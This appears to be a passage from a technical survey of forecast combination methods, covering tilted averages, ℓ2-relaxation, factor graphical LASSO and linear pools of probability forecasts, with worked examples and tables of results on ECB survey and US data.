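The weights on the individual forecasts always sum to one, whatever the coefficients bᵢ are. If the regression selects a single forecaster with b = 0.3, the combination is 70 per cent simple average and 30 per cent that forecaster's forecast. The selected forecaster therefore gets extra weight, and the others keep a small equal share.

They tested this on monthly US data from 1960 to 2019. For each of five series they made 119 forecasts, each from a regression on one predictor, then estimated the weights on 480 months and evaluated them on 120. This is an easier problem than the ECB survey because K (119) is well below T (480). They also ran the egalitarian methods, with and without first selecting forecasts by LASSO. The table gives the mean squared error one month ahead, relative to the simple average. The last column shows their own method, estimated by boosting,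 which builds up the coefficients in many tiny steps.

| Series | Ordinary regression | Egalitarian ridge on all 119 | LASSO selection, then egalitarian ridge | Tilted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real personal income | 1.631 | 1.006 | 0.982 | 0.961 |
| Consumer prices (CPI) | 2.064 | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| Consumer prices (PCE) | 1.516 | 0.902 | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Industrial production | 1.539 | 1.018 | 0.991 | 0.985 |
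| Unemployment rate | 1.175 | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.877 |

Selecting forecasters before applying egalitarian ridge lowered the error for all five series at the shortest horizon, but for only three series at two months and two series at three months.

Lee and Lee conclude that their tilted average does better than the partially egalitarian method in a wide range of cases, but their results depend on the estimator. When both methods use ridge, the partially egalitarian one has the lower error in 12 of the 15 combinations of series and horizon, and the same is true when both use the LASSO. With the adaptive LASSO, the tilted average has the lower error in most of the comparisons, and with boosting the two are about even.

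## Keeping all forecasters and modelling how their errors move together

Lee and Lee's tilted average keeps every forecaster in the combination. One reason to do so is that the LASSO's selection is unstable when forecasts are highly collinear. A pair of near-identical forecasters illustrates why.

### Forecasters who are nearly the same

Suppose that two forecasters have made identical forecasts in the past. The past combined forecasts then depend only on the sum of their weights, s, so every division of s into a and s − a fits the data equally well. The LASSO penalty |a| + |s − a| also equals s for every a between 0 and s, so it doesn't determine the division either. The ridge penalty a² + (s − a)² is smallest at a = s/2, so ridge gives the two forecasters equal weights.

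Real forecasters are never quite identical, so the LASSO does choose between them, but tiny differences can determine which one it chooses. Suppose forecaster A predicted 2 and 2.1 in two past quarters, and forecaster B predicted 2.1 and 2. The table gives their weights at λ = 1 for three possible pairs of outcomes.

| Outcomes | LASSO weights on A, B | Ridge weights on A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2.2 | 0.97, 0 | 0.49, 0.47 |
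| 2.1, 2.1 | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.48 |
| 2.2, 2 | 0, 0.97 | 0.47, 0.49 |

The outcomes in the first and last rows differ by 0.2 percentage points a quarter, which is within the range of ordinary revisions to GDP growth. Yet the LASSO moves all the weight from A to B, while the ridge weights change by about 0.02. The LASSO's choice matters mainly when A and B disagree next quarter, because the combination then follows one and ignores the other. If their individual errors are independent and equally large, following one forecaster doubles the variance from those errors compared with averaging the two.

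OSCAR, the penalty from section 4 that adds up the larger absolute weight in every pair of forecasters, equalises the weights of near-copies more strongly than ridge does. If two weights are a and s − a, the larger is smallest when both are s/2, and it rises at a constant rate on either side. The weights therefore stay exactly equal until making them differ improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. In the example, a pairwise penalty of 0.04 or more makes A's and B's weights equal for all three pairs of outcomes. However, OSCAR equalises only the absolute size of weights, so two forecasters in a group can have weights of 0.3 and −0.3. It also groups forecasters whose weights happen to be close, whether or not their errors are related.

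### The illusion of sparsity

Selection would still make sense if only a few predictors mattered. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tested whether this is true of economic data in general and concluded that such sparsity is often an illusion.

Giannone and colleagues' model predicts an outcome from many variables. Its prior makes each coefficient non-zero with probability q and draws the non-zero ones from a normal distribution centred on zero. A low q makes the model sparse, and a small variance shrinks the non-zero coefficients. Earlier methods had usually fixed either q or the variance in advance. Ridge regression, for instance, corresponds to q = 1. Giannone and colleagues gave every value of q the same prior probability and estimated both q and the variance from the data.

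| Prediction problem | Possible predictors | Observations | Models the data favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 30 predictors, but unclear which |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 countries | All predictors |
| Return on US stocks over Treasury bills | 16 | 68 years | All predictors, by a small margin |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | 1.4 million | An intermediate number, but unclear which |
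| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few predictors |
| US court rulings on takings of property | 138 | 312 | All predictors |

Only the murder data favoured a sparse model, where the square of income appeared in 65 per cent of the models. For industrial production, many different sets of about 30 predictors did roughly equally well. Giannone and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with 100 predictors and 200 observations. It recovered the true share of non-zero coefficients fairly well, except when the predictors explained very little of the outcome, when it tended to overestimate sparsity. A LASSO with a standard theoretical penalty dropped far too many predictors when all 100 mattered.

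They then compared forecasts on data not used to fit the models. Models with at most five or ten predictors generally did worse than the unrestricted model, except on the murder data. The number of predictors made little difference for the return on US stocks. The single best small model usually did worse than an average over many small models, so part of the loss in accuracy came from choosing just one.

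None of the six problems is a forecast combination, and all of them have more observations than predictors. The test on economic growth is the closest to a survey panel, because it estimated the models on a random half of the countries, with 45 observations for up to 60 coefficients. The dense model also did best in that test.

Advocates of selection can reply that a sparse rule may forecast well even if the truth is not sparse. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman call this the "bet on sparsity" in their statistics textbook. Sparse methods do well if few predictors matter, and little is lost by using them if many matter and the record is short, because no method will then recover the coefficients. The loss is especially small when forecasters share most of their error. If the common error has variance 1 and each forecaster adds independent noise of variance 0.1, averaging three forecasters gives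 an error variance of 1.033 and averaging sixty gives 1.002. Ignoring 57 of the sixty therefore raises the error variance by only 3 per cent, even though all sixty are equally informative. The small sets selected in the ECB experiments therefore do not show that only a few forecasters are informative.

The reply defends the LASSO less well against other kinds of shrinkage. When all the predictors mattered a little, Giannone and colleagues could avoid fitting noise by shrinking the coefficients without setting any to zero. They also point out that sparsity depends on how one describes the predictors. The simple average uses every forecaster, but it is also a model with one predictor, the average forecast. One can therefore look for a few groups of forecasters, or a few causes of shared error, instead of a few forecasters.

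### Relaxing the conditions for optimal weights

Shi, Su and Xie (2020), in *L2-Relaxation*, which a journal published in 2025, take the first of these routes. They start from a property of the Bates–Granger weights, which is that every forecaster's error has the same covariance with the combined error. On a short record, the estimated covariances are noisy, so forcing them to be exactly equal also fits the noise. Their method, ℓ2-relaxation, only requires them to be roughly equal:

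1. Estimate the error covariance matrix Σ from the past record.
2. For a set of weights w that sum to one, calculate each forecaster's covariance with the combination. These are the entries of Σ̂w, where Σ̂ is the estimate.
3. Accept the weights if all these covariances lie within a tolerance τ of some common value c.
4. Among all accepted sets, choose the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

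In symbols, the method minimises ∑ᵢwᵢ² over w and c, subject to

∑ᵢ wᵢ = 1 and |(Σ̂w)ᵢ − c| ≤ τ for every forecaster i

As in section 3, the weights with the smallest sum of squares are those closest to 1/K. The problem always has exactly one solution, even when K exceeds T.

With τ = 0 the covariances must be equal, and the solution is the Bates–Granger weights if Σ̂ has an inverse. If K exceeds T, Σ̂ has no inverse, and many sets of weights typically make the combined error constant over the whole record. At τ = 0 the method then picks the set closest to equal weights. As τ grows, the weights move toward 1/K. They reach it when τ is half the gap between the largest and smallest row averages of Σ̂, because the simple average then passes the test in step 3. If the row sums are all equal (the Golden Criterion from section 2), the gap is zero and the weights are equal at every τ.

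Suppose that forecasters A, B and C have estimated error variances of 1.05, 0.95 and 1. A's and B's errors have a covariance of 0.95, and C's errors are uncorrelated with both. A and B make nearly the same errors, so a sensible combination would give each of them about a quarter of the weight and C about half.

| τ | Weights on A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0 (Bates–Granger) | 0, 0.51, 0.49 |
| 0.01 | 0.20, 0.31, 0.49 |
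| 0.02 | 0.25, 0.27, 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 |
| 0.167 or more | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The Bates–Granger formula gives A no weight because two estimated variances differ by 0.1. The simplex constraint would not help, since these weights already satisfy it. A tolerance of 0.02 brings A and B almost level and barely changes C's weight. A ridge penalty that also leaves C with 0.48 gives A 0.17 and B 0.35. Ridge responds in proportion to every difference in the covariances, while a tolerance ignores differences smaller than itself.

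The theory generalises this example. Shi and colleagues assume that the forecasters belong to a few groups, and that members of a group share the main part of their errors. Σ̂ is then a matrix of constant blocks plus a smaller remainder, which contains individual noise and sampling error. If the blocks were known, the method with τ = 0 would give equal weights within each group, leaving only one weight to find per group. They prove that the weights estimated without knowing the groups approach these ideal weights as K and T grow, even if K grows much faster than T, and that the error variance on new data approaches the lowest possible one.

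Averaging a subset of forecasters is a special case. If the covariance between a good group and a poor group equals the variance of the good group's shared error, the ideal weights are zero for the poor group and equal within the good group. ℓ2-relaxation then comes close to what Diebold and Shin's peLASSO aims for, without a separate selection step.

The theorems require τ to be much larger than √G × √(log K / min(K, T)), which measures sampling noise, and much smaller than 1/G^2.5, where G is the number of groups. For K = 60 forecasters, T = 20 quarters and G = 2 groups, these limits are 0.64 and 0.18, so no τ lies between them. The conditions are asymptotic and constants can shift the limits, but the theorems give little support for using the method on a survey with a five-year window.

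### How ℓ2-relaxation performed

Shi and colleagues simulated panels with hidden groups and compared the method with several others. The table shows some of the results. The errors are mean squared errors minus 1, the variance of the part that nobody could forecast. In the "approximate" designs, members of a group are only roughly alike. The LASSO and ridge shrink toward equal weights, and the last column uses a version of Σ̂ that Ledoit and Wolf designed for large panels.

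| Groups | K, T | Groups known in advance | Simple average | Zero tolerance | LASSO | Ridge | ℓ2-relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, exact | 100, 50 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.34 |
| 6, exact | 300, 200 | 0.08 | 4.47 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 2, approximate | 100, 50 | 0.43 | 1.02 | 1.58 | 1.06 | 1.52 | 0.44 |
| 6, approximate | 300, 200 | 0.23 | 4.70 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.26 |

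The method comes close to the result for known groups, and its lead over the LASSO grows when the groups are only approximate. These designs favour it because they contain the groups that the theory assumes. The simple average also does unusually badly in them. With six exact groups, its total mean squared error, including the unforeseeable part, is about five times that of ℓ2-relaxation. No experiment on professional forecasters has found a gap of that size.

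The first test on real data used 94 Hollywood films and 95 statistical models of their box-office revenue. Shi and colleagues estimated the weights on between 54 and 84 randomly chosen films and forecast revenue for the rest, so there were always more models than observations. Their benchmark was a model-averaging method that Lehrer and Xie had used on the same films. The mean squared error of ℓ2-relaxation was 14 per cent lower than the benchmark's with 84 films and 31 per cent lower with 54. The LASSO and ridge did slightly worse than the benchmark. The peLASSO's error was 4.5 times the benchmark's with 84 films and 1.7 times with 54. In a typical run, ℓ2-relaxation gave negative weights to over 40 per cent of the models. This may explain the peLASSO's large errors, as its second step pulls the weights of the models it keeps toward equal positive values.

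The second test used inflation forecasts from the ECB survey for 1999 to 2018, with 30 forecasters and a window of 40 quarters. The table gives the mean squared error relative to that of the simple average of the 30 forecasts.

| Method | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| LASSO | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Ridge | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| ℓ2-relaxation, plain Σ̂ | 0.91 | 0.68 |
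| ℓ2-relaxation, Σ̂ with linear shrinkage | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| ℓ2-relaxation, Σ̂ with nonlinear shrinkage | 0.82 | 0.60 |

These gains are larger than most on the ECB survey, but they rest on at most 40 overlapping forecasts, and K is smaller than T. The choice of covariance estimate changes the one-year gain from 9 to 22 per cent, and with the plain estimate the method does worse than both the LASSO and ridge. The forecasters also show little sign of forming groups. Shi and colleagues plot the weights in five clusters, but they chose the boundaries by hand, and the weights run from below −0.3 to above 0.4.

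They also applied the method to 100 US stock portfolios. With 120 months of data, it had a higher Sharpe ratio than both equal weights and portfolios with limited short positions in all three sets of portfolios. With 60 months, fewer than the number of assets, it did so in only one set.

### Adding the simplex constraint

Liao, Shi and Zheng (2025), in *A Relaxation Approach to Synthetic Control*, also require that no weight be negative. They designed the method for synthetic control, where the unaffected places are the forecasters and the affected place is the outcome. They still minimise the sum of squared weights, but the conditions that must hold within a tolerance are those of a regression of the outcome on the unaffected places.

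With the new constraint, there may be no weights on the simplex that satisfy the conditions when τ is small. At τ = 0, every forecaster must have the same covariance with the combination, but a forecaster with zero weight usually has a higher covariance than the others. Take the two forecasters from section 3, with error variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of 1.8. Without the constraint, the weights go from (1.57, −0.57) at τ = 0 to equal weights at τ = 0.75. With it, there is no solution until τ reaches 0.4, where the weights are (1, 0).

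Liao and colleagues prove that, if the comparison places form groups, the weights again approach the ideal weights, which are equal within each group. Their proof allows more groups than common factors, which the original theory did not. They argue that researchers who have collected many possible comparisons may prefer to use them all, and that spreading the weight reduces risk. Their application measures the effect of Brexit on British GDP, so it is not direct evidence about forecast panels.

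### Penalising relationships instead of weights

Another way to keep everyone is to estimate the inverse of Σ directly. Statisticians call this inverse the precision matrix, and write it as Θ. The Bates–Granger weight of forecaster i is proportional to the sum of row i of Θ, which equals

(1 − ∑ⱼ bᵢⱼ) / vᵢ

Here bᵢⱼ is the coefficient on forecaster j's error in a regression of forecaster i's error on everyone else's, and vᵢ is the regression's residual variance. If the errors are normal, θᵢⱼ = 0 means that the errors of forecasters i and j are independent given all the other forecasters' errors.

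The graphical LASSO, which Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani published in 2008, assumes that many of these entries are zero. It chooses the Θ that minimises

trace(SΘ) − log det Θ + λ∑ᵢ≠ⱼ|θᵢⱼ|

where S is the sample covariance matrix. The first two terms measure how badly Θ fits the data, and without the penalty the solution is S⁻¹, if that exists. The penalty gives the problem a solution when K exceeds T. It applies to the relationships between forecasters and not to their weights, so it has no tendency to drop anyone. If λ is so large that every off-diagonal entry is zero, each forecaster gets a weight inversely proportional to past error variance. That is Bates and Granger's early method of ignoring correlations.

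Lee and Seregina (2024), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, argue that a sparse Θ is the wrong assumption for professional forecasters, because their errors have a large common part. Each error then helps explain all the others, so no entry of Θ is zero.

For example, suppose that ten forecasters all misjudge the same shock, which has variance 1. Five of them make an error of 0.8 times the shock, the other five an error of 1.2 times the shock, and each adds independent noise of variance 0.5. The off-diagonal entries of Θ then lie between −0.12 and −0.26, while the diagonal ones are 1.7 to 1.9. A penalty heavy enough to set these small off-diagonal entries to zero leaves the inverse-variance weights, which have an error variance of 0.95, compared with 1.05 for the simple average. The best possible weights reach 0.61 by using the second group's larger reaction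 to the shock to cancel part of the first group's, so the penalty loses most of the available gain.

Lee and Seregina therefore remove the common part before they look for zeros. They call the method the factor graphical LASSO, and had introduced it for investments in *Optimal Portfolio Using Factor Graphical Lasso* (2020). For forecasts it works as follows:

1. Predict each forecaster's average bias with a simple autoregression and subtract it from the errors.
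2. Use principal components to find a few common factors in the errors, and each forecaster's sensitivity to them. These sensitivities, or loadings, form a matrix B.
3. Subtract the common part and apply the graphical LASSO to what remains. This gives Θε, the precision matrix of the individual errors.
4. Combine the two parts with a standard matrix identity, Θ = Θε − ΘεB(Θf + B′ΘεB)⁻¹B′Θε, where Θf is the precision matrix of the factors.
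5. Calculate the weights from the row sums of Θ.

In the example, the errors that remain after step 2 are independent, so Θε is diagonal. With accurate loadings, the method would find the weights that give 0.61.

Lee and Seregina prove that the estimated weights converge to the optimal weights if Θε is sparse enough and 1′Θ1, the sum of all the entries of Θ, grows in proportion to K. The lowest possible error variance is 1/(1′Θ1), so the second assumption implies that it falls to zero as the panel grows. But a recession that nobody foresaw adds the same amount to everyone's error, and weights that sum to one cannot remove that shared error. The theory therefore fits forecasters who react differently to shared news better than forecasters who are all surprised in the same way.

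### Relationships that change over time

Forecasters' errors tend to move together more closely in a crisis, so a Θ estimated over a whole record may describe no period well. Lee and Seregina extend the method to records with structural breaks, which are dates at which the relationships change. They give observations from before a break less weight when estimating the loadings. They also estimate a separate Θε for each period, with a second penalty, β, on the difference between the matrices of neighbouring periods. With β = 0 the matrices are estimated separately, and a very large β makes them the same. They estimate the break dates from the data. In another version, a regime can return, because the regime depends on whether the variable being forecast is above or below its average over the previous four quarters.

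They tested both versions on the ECB survey up to early 2024, forecasting two quarters ahead with windows of 30, 40 and 50 quarters. The panels had 57 forecasters for GDP growth, 59 for inflation and 46 for unemployment, so forecasters outnumbered observations in most cases. The benchmark was the simple average.

Methods that removed common factors beat those that did not for most series. But removing the factors was not enough, because combinations that used the sample covariance matrix without sparsity were among the worst for every series. The version with breaks was usually in the statistically best group for GDP growth and inflation, but the version without breaks did better for unemployment. Lee and Seregina explain that the financial crisis and the pandemic caused strong breaks in GDP growth and inflation but not in unemployment.

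The panels include every forecaster who missed at most 45 per cent of the rounds, and a machine-learning algorithm filled in the missing answers. If it used the whole panel at once, later answers could have affected the values filled in for earlier rounds. The windows are also short for the number of choices the method makes. With 30 quarters, it estimates the weights on the first 20 and uses the last 10 to choose among 36 pairs of penalties. Lee and Seregina say that the method must do better than using only the data after a break, because β = 0 is one of the options. That holds for the quarters used to choose β, but not necessarily for later ones.

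Their other test combined 125 forecasts of each of four monthly US series, each from a model using a different economic indicator. The record was much longer, with 400 months to estimate the weights. Allowing for changing regimes improved the forecasts of both measures of consumer prices and of unemployment, but not of industrial production. Removing common factors helped less than it did on the ECB survey. Lee and Seregina's explanation is that models built on different indicators share less of their error than economists who read the same news. A simple autoregression, which combines no forecasts, did better here than on the survey and was in the statistically best group.

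## Probability forecasts, where weights must lie on the simplex

ℓ2-relaxation and the Bates–Granger formula can both give forecasters negative weights. This causes no difficulty when each forecast is a single number, but the ECB survey also asks for probabilities. A respondent divides 100 per cent among ranges of inflation, such as 1.5 to 2 per cent and 2 to 2.5 per cent. The combined probability of each range is then a weighted average of the respondents' probabilities for it. Statisticians call this combination a linear pool, or a mixture.

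### Negative probabilities and unlimited scores

Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2023), in *On the aggregation of probability assessments*, explain why a linear pool needs both parts of the simplex constraint. The first part, non-negative weights, prevents negative probabilities. Suppose forecaster A puts the chance of inflation above 2 per cent at 20 per cent and forecaster B puts it at 70 per cent. Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 then produce a chance of −5 per cent, and a chance of 105 per cent that inflation stays at 2 per cent or below. Weights that produced valid probabilities for every past forecast may still produce invalid ones next quarter if A and B disagree more.

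The second part, the fixed sum, is needed because economists usually judge probability forecasts by the log score, which is the average logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. A probability of 30 per cent scores −1.20 and a probability of 10 per cent scores −2.30, so higher is better. Each doubling of all the weights doubles the pool's "probability" for every outcome and raises the log score by 0.69, however accurate the forecasts were, so without a fixed sum there are no best weights. Least squares does not have this problem, because weights that are too large increase the squared errors.

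A LASSO penalty would determine only the sum of the weights. Subtracting λ∑ᵢwᵢ from the total log score and maximising over non-negative weights gives the simplex solution multiplied by T/λ. Any further regularisation has to take another form.

### Maximising the log score

Conflitti and colleagues estimate the weights by maximising the log score of the pool over the past record, an objective that Hall and Mitchell proposed in 2007:

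(1/T) ∑ₜ log(∑ᵢ wᵢpᵢₜ) subject to ∑ᵢ wᵢ = 1 and every wᵢ ≥ 0

Here pᵢₜ is the probability that forecaster i gave to the range in which outcome t fell. Maximising this score brings the pool as close as possible to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected difference between the logarithms of the true and pooled probabilities. Nobody knows the true probabilities, but they do not depend on the weights and so drop out of the maximisation.

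To find the weights, Conflitti and colleagues repeat one multiplication:

wᵢ ← wᵢ × (1/T) ∑ₜ (pᵢₜ / ∑ⱼ wⱼpⱼₜ)

1. Start with equal weights.
2. For each past quarter, calculate what share of the pool's probability for the outcome came from each forecaster.
3. Average each forecaster's shares over the quarters. These averages are the new weights.
4. Repeat until the weights barely change.

The shares add to one in every quarter, so the weights stay on the simplex. No step can lower the log score, because each step maximises a simpler function that equals the log score at the current weights and is never above it elsewhere. Conflitti and colleagues do not analyse convergence in detail. The method needs no matrix inverse, so it works for any number of forecasters.

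Suppose A gave the outcomes of two quarters probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and B gave them 0.1 and 0.3. At equal weights, the pool's probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. A's shares of these are 0.25/0.3 = 0.83 and 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and their average, 0.54, becomes A's new weight. Further rounds give A weights of 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60, converging to 0.625. Each round multiplies the weights by positive numbers, so the weight of a forecaster whose optimal weight is zero shrinks toward zero without reaching it.

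As with point forecasts, at most T forecasters get a positive weight, barring ties. The log score rises with the probability the pool gives each observed outcome, so the best pool always lies on the boundary of the convex hull of the forecasters' records. This rules out the many perfect fits that can occur with point forecasts.

### What earns a forecaster weight

At the solution, the ratio of a forecaster's probability for the observed outcome to the pool's probability has an average over the record of one for every forecaster with a positive weight, and at most one for the rest. Because this condition averages ratios rather than their logarithms, a forecaster who usually does badly can receive a positive weight by having given a relatively high probability to an outcome that surprised the others.

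Suppose A gave the outcome a probability of 0.4 in 19 quarters and zero in the twentieth, while B always gave 0.1 to each of ten ranges.

| Pool | Log score |
|---|---|
| A alone | minus infinity |
| B alone | −2.30 |
| Equal weights | −1.47 |
| Best weights (14/15 on A, 1/15 on B) | −1.17 |

B's forecasts contain no information about the economy, but a small weight on B protects the pool against A's overconfidence. If A had given the surprise a probability of more than about 0.66 per cent, B would have got no weight.

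In *Optimal prediction pools*, Geweke and Amisano (2011) found, both in theory and when pooling six models of S&P 500 returns, that models clearly inferior by the usual scores can have positive weights. They also showed that removing one model from the pool can reduce another model's positive weight to zero.

Bayesian model averaging, an older method, gives each model a weight proportional to the product of the probabilities it gave to past outcomes, if the prior probabilities are equal. A model whose log score averages 0.15 higher per quarter than another's over 75 quarters gets about 77,000 times as much weight. This makes sense if one of the models is true. Diebold and colleagues object that all of them are usually wrong, in which case the method ends up choosing one model instead of averaging. Statisticians now often use Bayesian stacking, which finds the simplex weights with the best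 score on data that the models were not fitted to (*Bayesian Ensembling*, 2025).

The log score does not depend on how a forecaster spread the remaining probability over the ranges that did not occur. Diebold and colleagues use the log score in their experiments but also describe the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between each range's forecast probability and the result (1 for the range that occurred, 0 for the others). Minimising the Brier score is again a least-squares problem on the simplex, with one row of data for each range in each quarter. Eleven ranges and 20 quarters give 220 rows, although the 11 rows for each quarter all depend on a single outcome.

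### Results for 63 forecasters

Conflitti and colleagues estimated the weights for their 63-forecaster panel from a moving five-year window, as they did for the point forecasts. They replaced each missing histogram with a uniform one. The table shows minus the log score, so lower is better.

| | Minus-log score, simplex weights | ECB average minus simplex (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.08 | 0.01 (0.02) |
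| Inflation | 1.93 | 0.24 (0.10) |

The inflation difference of 0.24 means that the weighted pool assigned about 27 per cent more probability to the actual outcome, on a geometric average over quarters, than the ECB's equal-weight average did. For GDP growth the difference is 1 per cent and could easily be due to chance. The point forecasts showed the same contrast between the two variables, over the same short test period of at most 28 rounds.

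The uniform histograms may account for part of the inflation gain. A respondent who missed many rounds looks like a very cautious forecaster in this panel, and giving that respondent weight protects the pool against surprises. The ECB average lacks this protection because it includes only the people who answered.

### Ridge and entropy penalties

The simplex solution discards most forecasters, and which ones it keeps depends on a short record. Diebold and colleagues therefore add penalties that pull the weights toward equality, starting with the ridge penalty λ∑ᵢ(wᵢ − 1/K)². On the simplex, this sum of squares differs from ∑ᵢwᵢ² only by a constant (section 3), so a ridge penalty centred on zero also pulls the weights toward equality. The paper prints the constant as (1 − 2K)/K instead of −1/K. With 20 forecasters, the printed version would make the squared distance −1.9 at equal weights,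 where it should be zero. This error does not change the effect of the penalty.

The second penalty treats the weights as a probability distribution over forecasters and measures how far it is from the uniform distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the weights is

−log K − (1/K)∑ᵢ log wᵢ

Dropping the constant and absorbing 1/K into λ leaves the entropy penalty, −λ∑ᵢ log wᵢ. It is smallest at equal weights and goes to infinity as any weight approaches zero, so every forecaster keeps a positive weight.

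The entropy penalty corresponds to a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for positive weights that sum to one. With the same parameter α for every forecaster, its density is proportional to the product of the wᵢ^(α−1). Adding the logarithm of this density to the total log score gives the penalised problem with λ = α − 1. At α = 1 the prior is flat and the solution is the plain simplex pool. As α grows, the weights approach 1/K.

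The multiplicative algorithm shows how strong a given λ is. With the entropy penalty, step 3 becomes

wᵢ ← (sum of i's shares over T quarters + λ) / (T + Kλ)

so each forecaster gets λ quarters' worth of credit before the record counts. With K = T = 20 and λ = 1, no weight can fall below 1/40 or rise above 21/40.

Both penalties can shrink the weights toward targets other than equal weights. Su and colleagues centre both on weights derived from past accuracy. They find that the entropy penalty makes the solution more sensitive to the target weights, and prefer the squared distance when the target is uncertain. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) combines candidate models generated from a written prompt, using a divergence penalty that pulls toward Bayesian model averaging weights. Stacking spread the weight over several models where model averaging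 had mostly chosen one, but the two methods were equally accurate on new data.

### A simulation with 20 forecasters and 20 periods

Diebold and colleagues tested the penalties on artificial data with K = T = 20. Each forecaster sees the predictable part of the outcome plus independent noise, and issues a normal distribution centred on that signal with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 for every forecaster in one design, and of 5 for half of them in the other. The table gives average log scores over 10,000 repetitions, with the average number of forecasters in the pool in brackets.

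| Method | Equally good forecasters | Half of them poor |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | −1.31 (5.3) | −1.31 (4.8) |
| Simplex with ridge | −1.15 (20) | −1.20 (8.7) |
| Simplex with entropy | −1.15 (20) | −1.27 (20) |
| Best past average of ten | −1.18 (10) | −1.19 (10) |
| Best past average of any size | −1.34 (3.7) | −1.34 (3.5) |
| Simple average | −1.15 (20) | −1.65 (20) |

These figures are from the journal article. The preprint, *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (Diebold, Shin and Zhang, 2022), has slightly different ones for the second design: −1.29 for the simplex, −1.19 with ridge and −1.64 for the simple average.

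When all forecasters are equally good, the simplex pool loses 0.16 by keeping only five. When half are poor, it does much better than the simple average but still drops about half of the good ones, many of which a moderate ridge penalty restores. An entropy penalty helps less because it cannot exclude the poor forecasters, and at λ = 1 it would give them at least a quarter of the total weight.

Diebold and colleagues chose the ridge and entropy λ ex post, and say the resulting performance is almost surely not achievable in practice. The best ridge λ was 15 in one design and about 2,500 in the other, so a forecaster would need to know which situation applied. The average of ten forecasters relies on similar foresight, because the second design has ten good forecasters. Choosing the size of the average from the past record gave worse results than the simplex.

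The simulation also exposes a limit of linear pools that no choice of weights removes. Let forecaster i's distribution have centre μᵢ and variance vᵢ, and let m be the pool's centre. The pool's variance is

∑ᵢwᵢvᵢ + ∑ᵢwᵢ(μᵢ − m)²

The second term is the disagreement among the forecasters. It increases the pool's variance, and the squared error of m is below the forecasters' average squared error by the same amount. So if each forecaster states the right variance, the pool's variance is too large by twice the disagreement.

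In the first design the forecasters understate their uncertainty, but the pool is still too wide. At equal weights its variance averages 1.20, while its centre has a mean squared error of 0.30. A normal distribution with that centre and a variance of 0.30 would have a log score of −0.82, against −1.15 for the simple average. Diebold and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, which is to combine the point forecasts and then use past errors to build a distribution around the result.

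### Inflation forecasts from 18 regular respondents

The same authors then pooled the ECB survey's one-year-ahead inflation histograms. Of the 103 respondents who took part between 1999 and 2019, they kept the 18 who never missed more than four rounds in a row. They filled in missing rounds with the average histogram of respondents who had scored similarly in the past.

A forecaster who gives the actual outcome a probability of zero even once gets a log score of minus infinity, so Diebold and colleagues changed such probabilities to 1 per cent. Oddly, this means a forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of zero scores better than one who gave it 0.5 per cent.

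They also added a nineteenth, fictitious forecaster who always gives each of the 11 ranges the same probability. Any positive weight on this forecaster ensures that the pool never gives an outcome zero probability, as in the example with B above. *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis* (2026) adds a very wide normal distribution to the forecasters' distributions in its pools, and still uses the log-score simplex pool and the equal-weight pool as benchmarks.

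The weights came from a 20-quarter window, and the test covered 75 quarters from 2001 to 2019.

| Forecast | Log score | Average number of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | −1.88 | 3.5 |
| Simplex with ridge | −1.86 | 5.0 |
| Simplex with entropy | −1.87 | 19 |
| Best past average of four | −1.87 | 4 |
| Best past average of up to four | −1.90 | 2.2 |
| Simple average | −1.98 | 18 |
| Best individual | −2.02 | 1 |
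| Median individual | −2.17 | 1 |
| Worst individual | −2.56 | 1 |

The two penalised pools again use the λ that was best in hindsight. The simplex pool has no λ, and it gave about 10 per cent more probability to the outcomes than the simple average did. It also beat the best individual by 0.14 in log score, which means about 15 per cent more probability on what happened. Diebold and colleagues report this margin as 7 per cent, but a percentage of a log score depends on the width of the ranges. The fictitious uniform forecaster would score −2.40 alone, which is better than the worst respondent.

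Ridge added only 0.02 to the simplex pool's score even with the best λ, and Diebold and colleagues conclude that there is little to gain beyond the simplex or a small average. The gain was much larger in the simulation, probably because most of each forecaster's error there was independent noise, which averaging more forecasters reduces. Economists in a survey share most of their errors, so adding back a fifth or tenth forecaster changes little. The scores have no standard errors, so it is hard to say how reliable even the simplex pool's 0.10 lead over the simple average is.

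Before the recession of 2008–09, inflation was often higher than the simple average implied, and the best average of up to four forecasters corrected this by moving probability from the 1 to 1.5 per cent range to between 1.5 and 2.5 per cent. After the recession, the simple average was too narrow, and the best average moved probability from the middle to below 0.5 and above 3 per cent. The theoretical tendency of pools to be too wide evidently did not apply to this panel, whose members were confident, agreed with each other and were surprised by the same outcomes.

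### Ninety forecasts of financial losses

*Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, by James Taylor and Chao Wang, uses the ridge penalty with a λ chosen ex ante to combine up to 90 methods of forecasting two quantities for six stock indices. The value-at-risk is the level that an index's daily return falls below on 2.5 per cent of days, and the expected shortfall is the average return on those days. The paper uses one set of simplex weights for the value-at-risk and another for the gap between the two quantities. Non-negative weights on the gap guarantee that the expected shortfall is the larger loss. They are not needed to prevent negative probabilities, because the method averages thresholds instead of probabilities.

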